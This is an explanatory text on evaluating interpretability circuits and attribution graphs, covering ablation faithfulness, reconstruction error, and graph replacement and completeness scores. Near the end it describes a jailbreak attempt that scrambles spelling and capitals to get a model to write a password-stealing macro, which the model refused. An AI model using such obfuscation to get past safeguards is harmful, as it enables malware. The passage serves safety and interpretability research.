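In Llama, a feature for words beginning with J had a synergy of about −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", so together they contribute less than the sum of their separate contributions. Its synergy with a later feature for given names was about +0.156, so that pair contributes more than the sum. Chen and colleagues used synergy to promote features just below the cut-off. This reduced the average divergence on Llama from 1.33 to 1.22 at 50 occurrences, but the advantage had disappeared by 200.

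A feature can be involved in a task even if ablating it has no effect. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both may break the task. Ablating everything outside the circuit at once avoids this problem.

As a baseline for the whole procedure, Chen and colleagues also picked active features at random. They needed about 4,000 to match the divergence of the best 100. That is nearly all the active features on an average Llama prompt, and even a random set that large will usually miss a few of the most important ones. The comparison shows that the ranking finds features that matter, but almost any sensible ranking would beat a random one, and the simpler baselines in the table are a harder test.

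The faithfulness results are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues use the same formula as Marks and colleagues, except that $m(\emptyset)$ is the logit difference of the fully corrupted baseline, so the two sets of values are not directly comparable. With 100 occurrences on IOI, the attribution method scored 0.34 for Llama and 0.39 for Gemma, though Gemma's standard deviation across prompts was about 0.4, as large as the average itself. With 800 occurrences, the scores rose to 0.76 and 0.90. Chen and colleagues think people struggle to understand circuits with 400 or more features, so here too the circuits people can read are much smaller than those that reproduce the behaviour.

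A tolerable score also does not guarantee that a small circuit keeps the interesting parts. In "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to Arthur", one Llama feature is active on the "and" that joins the two names. The circuit with 100 occurrences includes this feature, but the one with 50 does not. The smaller circuit has lost a piece of the sentence's grammar, and a reader could not tell which piece from its overall score.

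### A high score and the order of steps

Researchers can also optimize the score directly. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a forum post, describes learning a mask that switches each SAE feature on or off so that a small set of features preserves performance on the task. Mask learning finds smaller circuits than earlier methods for the same recovered logit difference, but a score that has been optimized is no longer independent evidence for the circuit.

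Another post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that pruning can "find" circuits that were not really present in the trained model. It concerns models trained to have mostly zero weights, not SAE features, but the argument applies to masks in general. Earlier work had found that masking can produce good performance on vision tasks even in a network with random weights. Such a network has no mechanism for the task, so the mask must have created one by choosing which parts to leave connected. Testing on held-out data does not rule this out, since a circuit made by the mask may work on new examples too. Correct predictions about the intact model are better evidence. For example, the Gemma 9B researchers used their account of the algorithms to design inputs on which the full model fails in the way they expected.

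A circuit can contain exactly the right features and still have the wrong edges. Marks and colleagues estimate the strength of edges and draw them in their diagrams, but they ablate only nodes when they compute faithfulness. Every connection between the surviving nodes stays as it was in the model, whether or not the diagram includes it, so two diagrams with the same nodes and different edges always get the same faithfulness score.

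For example, let the input $x$ be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, equally often, and let the model have two features, $a$ and $b$. The correct output is $x$, and the metric is the average of the output times $x$. In the first model, the features form a chain, with $a = x$, $b = a$, and an output of $b$. In the second, both features read the input directly, so $a = x$ and $b = x$, and the output is $(a + b)/2$. Both models score 1 on the metric, and both score 0 when the two features are fixed at their average of zero. The circuit $\{a, b\}$ therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 in either model, so a researcher who drew the chain for the second model would still get perfect scores on both.

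Ablating the connection from $a$ to $b$ would expose the mistake, because only the chain has that connection. Ablating $a$ alone and letting $b$ respond would also expose it, because the score drops to 0 in the chain but to 0.5 in the model with two parallel routes.

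## Running the model on reconstructed activations

Most of the ablation tests above leave the reconstruction errors in the model or count them as nodes. Researchers can also remove the errors, run the model on activations reconstructed from the features alone, and compare its behaviour with the original model's. This tests the whole dictionary before anyone chooses a circuit. If all the features together can't reproduce a behaviour, a circuit made only of those features is probably incomplete.

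### Error at one layer

The least strict measure does not involve running the rest of the model. For an MLP output $y$ with average $\bar y$ and reconstruction $\hat y$, a common form of the normalized error, used in *DifFRACT*, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2}$$

A dictionary that always produced the average would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Because the formula squares lengths, a small percentage can mean a large error. Ameisen and colleagues reported errors of 11.5 and 21.7 per cent for their largest CLTs. The square roots are 0.34 and 0.47, so the error vectors are very roughly a third and a half as long as the vectors the CLTs are meant to reproduce. An error figure is also hard to interpret without the L0, since reconstruction gets easier as more features are active. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had the larger error despite its higher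 L0.

An average over layers can hide poor reconstruction in some of them. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on CLIP, an image model that classifies pictures by comparing them with text labels. For one version of CLIP, their best CLT left about 9 per cent of the variance unexplained on average. The first and last layers had at most 4 per cent unexplained, but layers 7 to 9 had about 14 per cent.

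The measure also weights all directions equally. Suppose that whether the subject is singular or plural accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in some activation. A dictionary that lost only this information would have an excellent error of 0.01, but the model would then fail at subject-verb agreement.

### One layer replaced

A stricter test is to put the reconstruction into the model at one layer, run the later layers as usual and see how the output changes. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this with Llama-3-8B on ordinary web text, replacing the residual stream at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction and not adding the reconstruction error back.

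| Layer replaced | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token as the original | 0.8% | 0% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 36.2% | 46.6% | 49.6% | 67.0% |
| KL divergence (bits) | 12.1 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Increase in loss (bits) | 10.4 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

At layers 4 and 8, replacing this one activation almost entirely destroys the model's performance. Part of the reason may be that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features per token, whether or not the SAE was trained with that rule. The figures may therefore understate how well the SAEs perform in normal use.

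Errors in the residual stream also do more damage than errors in an MLP's output, as the ablation tests without error nodes showed. This is why replacing the residual stream at one layer in one study can do more damage than replacing the outputs of all MLPs in another.

### Every MLP replaced

The strictest test is to run the full replacement model without any error correction. Ameisen and colleagues found that with their largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. Agreement rose with the size of the CLT, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders.

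The 50 per cent comes from a filtered sample, not from ordinary text. The researchers sampled prompts and target tokens at random, but kept only those where the original model was right and less than 80 per cent confident. They wanted to exclude "boring" tokens, such as the end of a word that has only one plausible ending. A replacement model would usually get those right too, so excluding them probably lowered the score. Excluding the original model's mistakes may have raised it, because when a model is wrong, it has often given several tokens similar probabilities, and a small disturbance can then change which one ranks first.

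Agreement on the top token is also a crude measure. If the original model gives "the" a probability of 0.34 and "a" 0.31, and the replacement gives them 0.32 and 0.33, the models count as disagreeing although their predictions are almost the same. If the top token's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.30 and no other token overtakes it, they count as agreeing. KL divergence compares the whole distributions and would rate the first case as the closer match.

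### Why the errors compound

An error of 11.5 per cent at a typical layer sounds compatible with much better agreement than 50 per cent. However, researchers measure that error on the original model's activations, and in the replacement model only the first transcoder layer receives those. Let $x_\ell$ be the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ in the original model, and let $\delta_\ell$ be the amount by which the replacement model's input differs from it. Write $M_\ell$ for the MLP and $T_\ell$ for the transcoder. The replacement's output is then wrong by

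$$T_\ell(x_\ell+\delta_\ell) - M_\ell(x_\ell) = \underbrace{T_\ell(x_\ell) - M_\ell(x_\ell)}_{\text{error on the original input}} + \underbrace{T_\ell(x_\ell+\delta_\ell) - T_\ell(x_\ell)}_{\text{response to earlier errors}}$$

The published reconstruction error covers only the first term. Both terms go into the residual stream, where they add to $\delta_\ell$ and become part of the next layer's input. Attention responds to the difference too, and may move information from the wrong position. (In a CLT, $T_\ell$ also depends on features from earlier layers, which are subject to the same problem.)

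The total error grows faster when the errors from different layers point in similar directions. Suppose ten layers each add a new error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total length is about 3.2. If they all point the same way, it is 10. If they all point the same way and each layer also amplifies the error it receives by 10%, it is about 16.

The features' thresholds can amplify earlier errors. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and a preactivation of 1.05, errors that lower the preactivation by 0.1 reduce the feature's activation from 1.05 to zero. In a CLT, this removes the feature's contribution to every later layer it writes to.

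Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal looked for amplification by comparing the original and altered runs at increasing distances from the replaced layer. In Llama-3-8B, errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 were already noticeable at the start and grew sharply within one or two blocks. Errors introduced at layer 24 or later started small and hardly grew. The later layers in the table therefore do better both because the SAE reconstructs them more accurately and because the rest of the model amplifies the error less. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern does not hold for all transformers.

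### Replacement tests from 2026

Several studies from 2026 report much better figures than 50 per cent, but they used different tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models extract facts from a conversation, decide what to do with stored facts, and answer questions from them. It uses per-layer transcoders for four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The replacement models had the same top token as the originals on 97.3 to 98.7 per cent of prompts. There were 50 prompts for each of the three operations, so the best and worst models differ by two prompts out of 150.

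Mao and colleagues do not say whether they added the reconstruction errors back in this test, but they probably did. The average KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026, which would be surprisingly low if approximations had replaced 28 to 40 MLPs in a row. With the errors restored, the match would be exact apart from rounding, and the reported figures are much closer to that. Mao and colleagues also build their graphs from a local replacement model that includes error terms.

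They found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, and they argue that the 98.7 per cent agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. If they restored the errors, the agreement does not rule this out, because poor transcoders would have scored just as well.

The prompts were also easy. Each ended with the opening of a fixed JSON structure, so the next token was the start of the answer. For the operation that manages stored facts, the answer was ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. A high score on these prompts, even without error terms, would not imply a high score on the uncertain predictions that Ameisen and colleagues selected.

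*DifFRACT* includes a test that definitely leaves out the reconstruction errors, run on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. The researchers replaced 32 MLPs at once, two in each of the first 16 blocks. They call the result the full replacement model, although the other 41 of the 57 blocks ran unchanged. Over 512 prompts, the final latents (the numbers that the generator decodes into an image) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's. The images kept their general composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

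A similarity of 0.78 is hard to judge without knowing how similar the latents of two unrelated images would be. Image generation also tolerates small errors better than next-token prediction does, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A second experiment in *DifFRACT* shows how much restoring the errors helps. With the errors added back and the replacement limited to one of the four steps, the similarity was 0.985 for the first step and practically 1 for the last. The small remaining difference comes from rounding errors, which have three more steps in which to grow if they enter at the first. Rounding accounts for very little of the gap between 0.78 and 1.

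Chatzoudis and colleagues tested CLTs in CLIP's 12-layer vision transformers, also without error correction. CLIP divides an image into patches, processes a vector for each one, and collects the information it needs for classification in an extra vector called the class token. The researchers replaced MLP outputs from some layer up to the last and measured classification accuracy. These are the results for the version of CLIP that uses larger patches, with replacement at all positions:

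| Dataset | Original | Last 2 layers | Last 5 layers | Last 9 layers | All 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 41.3% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 75.4% | 68.9% |

Replacing only the last few layers barely lowers accuracy, but replacing earlier layers as well lowers it more. This is consistent with errors compounding across layers, though the model may also depend more on its early layers. When the researchers replaced all 12 layers, per-layer transcoders did slightly better than CLTs, scoring 53.9, 39.5 and 70.1 per cent on the three datasets. The advantage that Ameisen and colleagues found for CLTs in a language model therefore doesn't carry over to this case.

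When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all 12 MLP outputs for the class token alone, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original in almost every case. They suggest that the class token tolerates errors because its reconstruction draws on many layers. Another, simpler explanation is that the patch tokens still went through the original MLPs, so the class token could receive nearly correct information from them through attention.

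Accuracy is also a less strict measure than agreement, because a replacement could match the original model's accuracy while getting different images right. The original model is wrong on more than a third of the CIFAR-100 images, which leaves room for such differences. The increase from 61.7 to 62.1 per cent in the table looks like an improvement, but it is also a small departure from the original model.

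| Study | MLPs replaced | Errors added back | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All, in an 18-layer language model | No | Text where the model was right but less than 80% confident | Same top token on 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | All, in four Qwen-3 models | Not stated, probably yes | 150 prompts per model, each ending in a fixed JSON opening | Same top token on 97.3 to 98.7% |
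| *DifFRACT* | 32, in 16 of 57 blocks | No | 512 image prompts | Latent cosine similarity of 0.78 |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | All 12, at all positions | No | Standard image classification | Accuracy down by 4 to 12 points |

These results cannot be ranked against each other. The 50 per cent figure from 2025 is still the most informative for language models, because the test used varied text, replaced every MLP and included no error terms.

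### The structure of the error

Early evidence suggested that the reconstruction error is not random noise, so a circuit that leaves it out may miss part of the mechanism. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more, by a factor of 2 to 4.5 in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

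*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes later work in which Stefan Heimersheim and co-authors replaced the random directions with the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. The likely reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random direction mostly points where the model's activations rarely go, and moving along it may have little effect on later layers. The difference between two activations points where the model does store information. By that standard SAE errors are not unusually harmful, but they still do about as much damage as a move of the same size towards a different real activation.

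Engels and colleagues then showed that much of the error is predictable. They fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the error $\epsilon(x)$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variance explained.

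The error is a fixed function of the activation, so some predictability is inevitable, but it is surprising that a linear map predicts the error so well. This could happen, for example, if the model uses some direction on nearly every token. A sparse dictionary might not represent such a direction well, and the error would then contain the activation's component along it, which is a linear function of $x$. Errors of this kind contain information that is present in the model's activations but missing from the features.

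Larger dictionaries reduce only part of this error. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers they examined, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. SAEs trained on this nonlinear part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear part, so it may contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. Both parts increased the model's loss in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to ignore.

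### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a formal criterion for when an SAE preserves enough of a model's behaviour. They bound the original model's expected loss using only measurements that involve the SAE. Leaving out terms that vanish as the test sample grows, the bound is

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon_{loss} + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(M)$ is the expected loss of the original model, and $R(h)$ is the expected loss of the model running on the SAE's reconstruction, restricted to features that were active on a separate calibration dataset. The second term, $\epsilon_{loss}$, is the average absolute difference in loss that the reconstruction causes. The last term is the product of $\eta$, the probability that a new input requires a feature that was not active on the calibration dataset, and $\Delta$, the largest possible difference in loss. The SAE is certified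 if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

Layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 of Llama-3-8B passed, although layer 20 needed 450,000 test sequences. Layers 4 to 16 would fail with any amount of data. In a separate comparison that used one layer per model, the SAE for GPT-2 Small passed with 2,000 sequences and the SAE for Gemma-2B passed with about 3,000.

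The certificate is very easy to earn. The reconstruction raises the loss by roughly $\epsilon_{loss}$, so $R(h)$ is about $R(M) + \epsilon_{loss}$ and the whole bound is about $R(M) + 2\epsilon_{loss}$ when $\eta$ is small. The original model's loss is 5.3 bits, so with enough data an SAE can pass as long as it adds less than about 5.8 bits. An increase that large would cut the typical probability of the correct token (after Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's smoothing) by a factor of more than 50. The layer 20 SAE earns a certificate even though it reduces that probability about elevenfold and keeps the original top token only 36 per cent of the time.

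Researchers can measure the original model's loss directly and bound it more tightly, so this bound is not the best way to learn about it. The bound's three terms are more useful than the pass mark, because they separate the damage done by reconstruction from the problem of unfamiliar features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and do not present the certificate as evidence about what individual features mean or cause.

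### What a low error leaves open

Better dictionaries may reduce all these errors, but a low error would still be weak evidence that the features are the ones the model uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar reconstruction scores and similar automated ratings of how interpretable their features were. A random transformer has learned nothing, so good scores alone can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

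SAEs also learn to reconstruct activations well long before their features settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss of SAEs trained on a small modular-arithmetic transformer levelled off by epoch 20. At that stage, SAEs trained from different random starting points had features no more alike than those of random dictionaries, and the features kept converging for more than 1,000 further epochs. Two dictionaries can therefore have equally low reconstruction error but break the same activation into different features.

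A transcoder may also compute its output differently from the model. Suppose an MLP detects plural subjects from the noun, but every plural noun in the training text follows "these" or "many". A transcoder feature that responded only to those two words would reconstruct the MLP's output perfectly on that text, but the attribution graph would wrongly trace the output to those words instead of the noun. The mistake would show up on a sentence that begins "The dogs", where the MLP would detect the plural and the transcoder feature would not.

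Other mistakes would not show up on any sentence. The expressions $2(a+b)$ and $2a+2b$ are always equal, but only the first involves computing the sum $a+b$. Requiring a CLT to match every layer's output rules out some alternatives of this kind, since the model may write the sum to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. But the CLT could match that output and still compute the final answer directly from $a$ and $b$, because its features can write to any later layer. The model and the CLT would then differ only if someone changed the sum without changing $a$ or $b$.

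## Counting how much influence passes through error nodes

Running the model without the reconstruction errors tests a whole dictionary, but gives little information about the graph for a particular prompt. An attribution graph keeps the errors as error nodes, so researchers can measure how much of the graph depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, the graph replacement score and the graph completeness score. Researchers can calculate both from the graph's edges alone, without running the model again.

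### From edges to influence

The first step is to put all the edges on a common scale by taking the absolute value of each edge weight and dividing it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The feature in the earlier example has edges of 3.0 and 1.5 from two features, −0.5 from a third and 1.0 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 6.0, so the error node supplies 17 per cent of the input. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would make the error node's share 18 per cent.

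Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes directly from source $s$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $A^2$ adds up all paths of two steps, $A^3$ all paths of three steps, and so on. The influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series has finitely many nonzero terms because every edge leads from an earlier point in the computation to a later one. The closed form on the right follows because multiplying $(I - A)$ by $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ cancels everything except $I$.

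A node's logit influence is its entry in the logit's row of $B$. If the graph has several logits, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the probabilities the model gives to those tokens.

Here is an invented graph with one token, two features and one logit:

| Target | Share from the token | Share from F1 | Share from F2 | Share from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
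| F1 | 0.9 | – | – | 0.1 |
| F2 | – | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Logit | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 |

F2 has a logit influence of 0.6. F1 reaches the logit only through F2, so its influence is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The token has a direct edge to the logit and a path through F1 and F2, so its influence is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.578. Error nodes feed into the logit, F2 and F1, and their total influence is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.422.

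The influences of the token nodes and error nodes add up to 1. These are the only nodes without inputs, so every path traced back from the logit must end at one of them.

### The two scores

The graph replacement score is the share of this influence that comes from tokens. Writing $u_s$ for the logit influence of node $s$,

$$R = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} u_s}{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} u_s + \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} u_s}$$

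The invented graph has a replacement score of 0.578.

The graph completeness score looks only at each node's immediate inputs. For each feature and logit $t$, let $e_t$ be the share of its input that comes from error nodes. The score is the average of $1 - e_t$, weighted by how much each node matters for the output:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ is a feature's logit influence or, for a logit, its probability (scaled so that the logits' weights sum to 1). In the example, the logit has weight 1, F2 has 0.6 and F1 has 0.42:

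$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.42 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.6 + 0.42} = \frac{1.598}{2.02} \approx 0.79$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. F2 gets 70 per cent of its input from F1, and completeness counts all of that as explained, even though part of F1's own input is error. The replacement score follows each path to its end, so error at each step lowers it further. In a chain where each node gets 90 per cent of its input from the node before and 10 per cent from an error node, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, while the replacement score falls from 0.9 after one step to 0.48 after seven.

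The two scores are in fact tied together. The error shares $e_t$, multiplied by their weights and added up, equal the total influence of the error nodes, which is $1 - R$. Therefore

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{W}$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights. $W$ is also the average number of steps from the logit back to a token or error node, here 2.02. If two graphs have the same replacement score, the one with longer paths has the higher completeness score.

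Both scores have weaknesses because they use absolute values. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from two other features and +1 from an error node. The error contributes half of the feature's preactivation of 2, but only 5 per cent of the total absolute value. A dictionary that breaks activations into large features with opposite effects can therefore look more complete than it is. Errors from different layers that cancel each other make a dictionary look less complete than it is, since each error counts in full.

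A direct edge from a token to the logit also counts as fully explained, although it involves no feature. In the invented graph, a dictionary with no features would still have a replacement score of 0.2 if the logit's other inputs all became error. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline, and the score a graph would get without features depends on the model and the prompt.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

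Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". Both dictionaries had 10 million features.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness, with error nodes supplying about a fifth of the inputs that matter in each. But with the scores put in, the formula gives an average of about 2.0 steps for the CLT graph and 2.9 for the PLT graph, so errors have more chances to enter the PLT graph. On this prompt, most of the CLT's advantage comes from having fewer steps.

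Shorter paths raise the replacement score whether or not the model follows them. A CLT may therefore score higher by skipping steps that the model actually takes, which makes its description of the model less accurate.

The pattern from the single prompt also held across a set of 260 prompts. Moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

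Better reconstruction does not always mean a better replacement score. A joint replication report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, includes skip transcoders as one example. These add a linear connection from the MLP's input to its predicted output, alongside the features. They had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but generally no better replacement scores. This is probably because the linear connection passes on whatever is in the residual stream, including errors from earlier layers. Those errors help the reconstruction match the MLP's output, but their influence still traces back to error nodes.

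In the other case, the researchers further trained skip transcoders for GPT-2 to make the full replacement model's predictions match the original's. The replacement model became more like GPT-2, with the KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graph replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Despite its name, the graph replacement score therefore can't substitute for running the replacement model.

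### What pruning costs

The scores above can describe a full graph, but people read pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues prune in two stages. They first rank the nodes by logit influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80 per cent of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's logit influence, and keep the top edges that together account for 98 per cent of the total edge score.

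Recalculating the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors shows how much pruning lowers them. If pruning removed F1 from the invented graph, all of F2's input would count as error. The replacement score would fall from 0.578 to 0.2 and the completeness score from 0.79 to 0.5. Removing a feature from the middle of a path lowers the scores a lot because the contribution of everything before it on the path is lost too.

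For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the results at four node thresholds were:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning lowers the score more as the graph gets smaller. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by only 0.04, but going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. At the default setting, 30 per cent of the inputs to important nodes come from errors or from features that the reader can't see. Keeping 80 per cent of the influence does not mean keeping 80 per cent of the behaviour, because the total counts each path once for every node on it.

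The dictionary's sparsity before pruning also affects the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues compared GPT-2 transcoders at several sparsity levels, pruning the graphs from each by different amounts. For a given final graph size, the best scores came from dictionaries with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph kept. Scores were worse when they trained a very sparse dictionary and left the graph unpruned, or when they relied too much on pruning.

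The diagrams in papers are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs. Neuronpedia, a public website where people build and annotate graphs, does score such diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that these scores count only features that the user has put into a group, which leaves out any other features in the graph, even perfectly clear ones. The scores are therefore a better guide to how much a finished diagram covers, but they can't be compared with scores for full graphs.

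### Same names, different calculations

Much of the work on open models uses the open-source library circuit-tracer. The paper that introduced it (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives no formulas of its own for the scores and refers readers to the replacement score of Ameisen and colleagues. The remaining choices can change the scores.

The error share of a pruned graph depends on how removed features are counted as error. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed feature's contribution to that of the error node at the same layer and position, then take the absolute value of the sum. Suppose a target receives +5 from a feature that stays, +2 from a feature that pruning removes and −2 from that error node. Before pruning, the error's share is 2/9, or 22 per cent. After pruning, the +2 and −2 cancel and the share is zero, so removing a feature has made the graph look better. Taking absolute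 values before adding would give 4/9, or 44 per cent.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count features whose inputs haven't been traced. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and computing the inputs to all of them takes too much memory. The *circuit-tracer* library has a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, according to its PyPI page. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a version of the method that traces the most influential nodes first and counts untraced nodes as errors while it runs. The score for a partly traced graph can therefore depend on how long the search ran.

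Pruning thresholds also vary. The PyPI page lists a default of 98 per cent for edges, but the worked example from Hanna and colleagues uses 95 per cent, as does *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) apply completeness and replacement scores to graphs whose features describe a whole turn of a conversation, using the average activation over its tokens. A good score for such a graph doesn't mean the same thing as one for a graph of individual tokens.

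### Higher scores for smaller models

These differences matter for interpreting the best figures so far. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.80 and 0.61 for the "telephone" prompt.

Better reconstruction can't be the explanation, because the CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained left about 25 per cent of the variance unexplained, more than twice the 11.5 per cent error of the largest CLT for the 18-layer model.

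The difference in models is probably part of the reason. The GPT-2 skip transcoders in the replication report scored 0.72, nearly double the 0.37 for PLTs on the "telephone" prompt. Both are per-layer dictionaries, so GPT-2 may be an easier model to score well on, since it has only 12 layers and therefore fewer places for errors to enter.

The prompts behind Draye and colleagues' averages may also be easier, but they do not describe them. The only graph they show with a score is for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', which has a replacement score of 0.77. It is also unclear whether the scores for the "telephone" prompt are from before or after pruning, which lowers scores.

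Sparsity is harder to compare because Draye and colleagues may be reporting L0 per layer, as they do dictionary size. Their mean L0 is 10.0 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model. If their figures are per layer, about 120 features are active per token in GPT-2 and about 360 in Llama, and more active features leave less for the error nodes to supply.

The completeness score also looks a little high given the replacement score. By the formula above, a completeness score of 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8 imply paths that average four steps, twice as many as in the CLT graph for the "telephone" prompt. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded. The completeness average may also include tokens and error nodes, which would raise the score because these nodes have no inputs and therefore no error inputs. Including them would raise the invented graph's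 completeness from 0.79 to 0.86.

The CLT-Forge scores are therefore no evidence that its graphs explain more than earlier ones did. Testing that would require comparing the graphs on the same model and prompts with the same code. The scores do show that a graph can score well even when reconstruction is mediocre, which is a reason to report both the scores and the reconstruction quality.

### A prompt that the features can't read

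The scores are most useful as a warning about individual prompts. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that would steal passwords. The model refuses, even though most of the request is written with scrambled spelling and random capitals to get past its safeguards.

The graph has features related to refusal at the point where the answer begins, so it shows that the model recognized the request as harmful, but not how. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, which have no inputs, so we can't trace the computation back any further. The model evidently worked out what the words meant, or at least that they were suspicious, but the features did not capture this.

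The likely reason is that few texts in the CLT's training data looked like this, so it never learned features for them. This is a problem for safety research, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often deliberately unusual. An average score over ordinary text would not reveal the problem. The problem also affects other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that many of their graphs for open models had too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

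Error nodes at least make the gap visible in these cases, but the graph can also omit an essential part of the computation with no error node to mark it.

### Why the model looked there

Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they leave out how the model computed those patterns. Error nodes don't capture this omission, because every edge that passes through an attention head is exact for the recorded attention weights.

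In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph leaves out why the model attended to "Sally". A small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs can do the same task. Transcoders replace only MLPs, so a graph for this model would have no error nodes and both scores would be exactly 1, even though the graph would be missing the whole mechanism.

A multiple-choice question shows how much this can hide. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph for the answer "B", the main source is a feature active on text following "(b)", and another path starts from the letter "B" itself. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

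The researchers looked outside the graph and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer. The researchers tentatively suggest that the features attract the model's attention to the right option. A feature that acts only in this way has no edges to the output in an attribution graph, so its logit influence is zero and pruning would remove it first. They also mention that the model may instead mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use this to find the letter directly.

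Smaller gaps of this kind can be easy to miss. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word matters mainly because it affects where the model attends.

### Tracing attention to features

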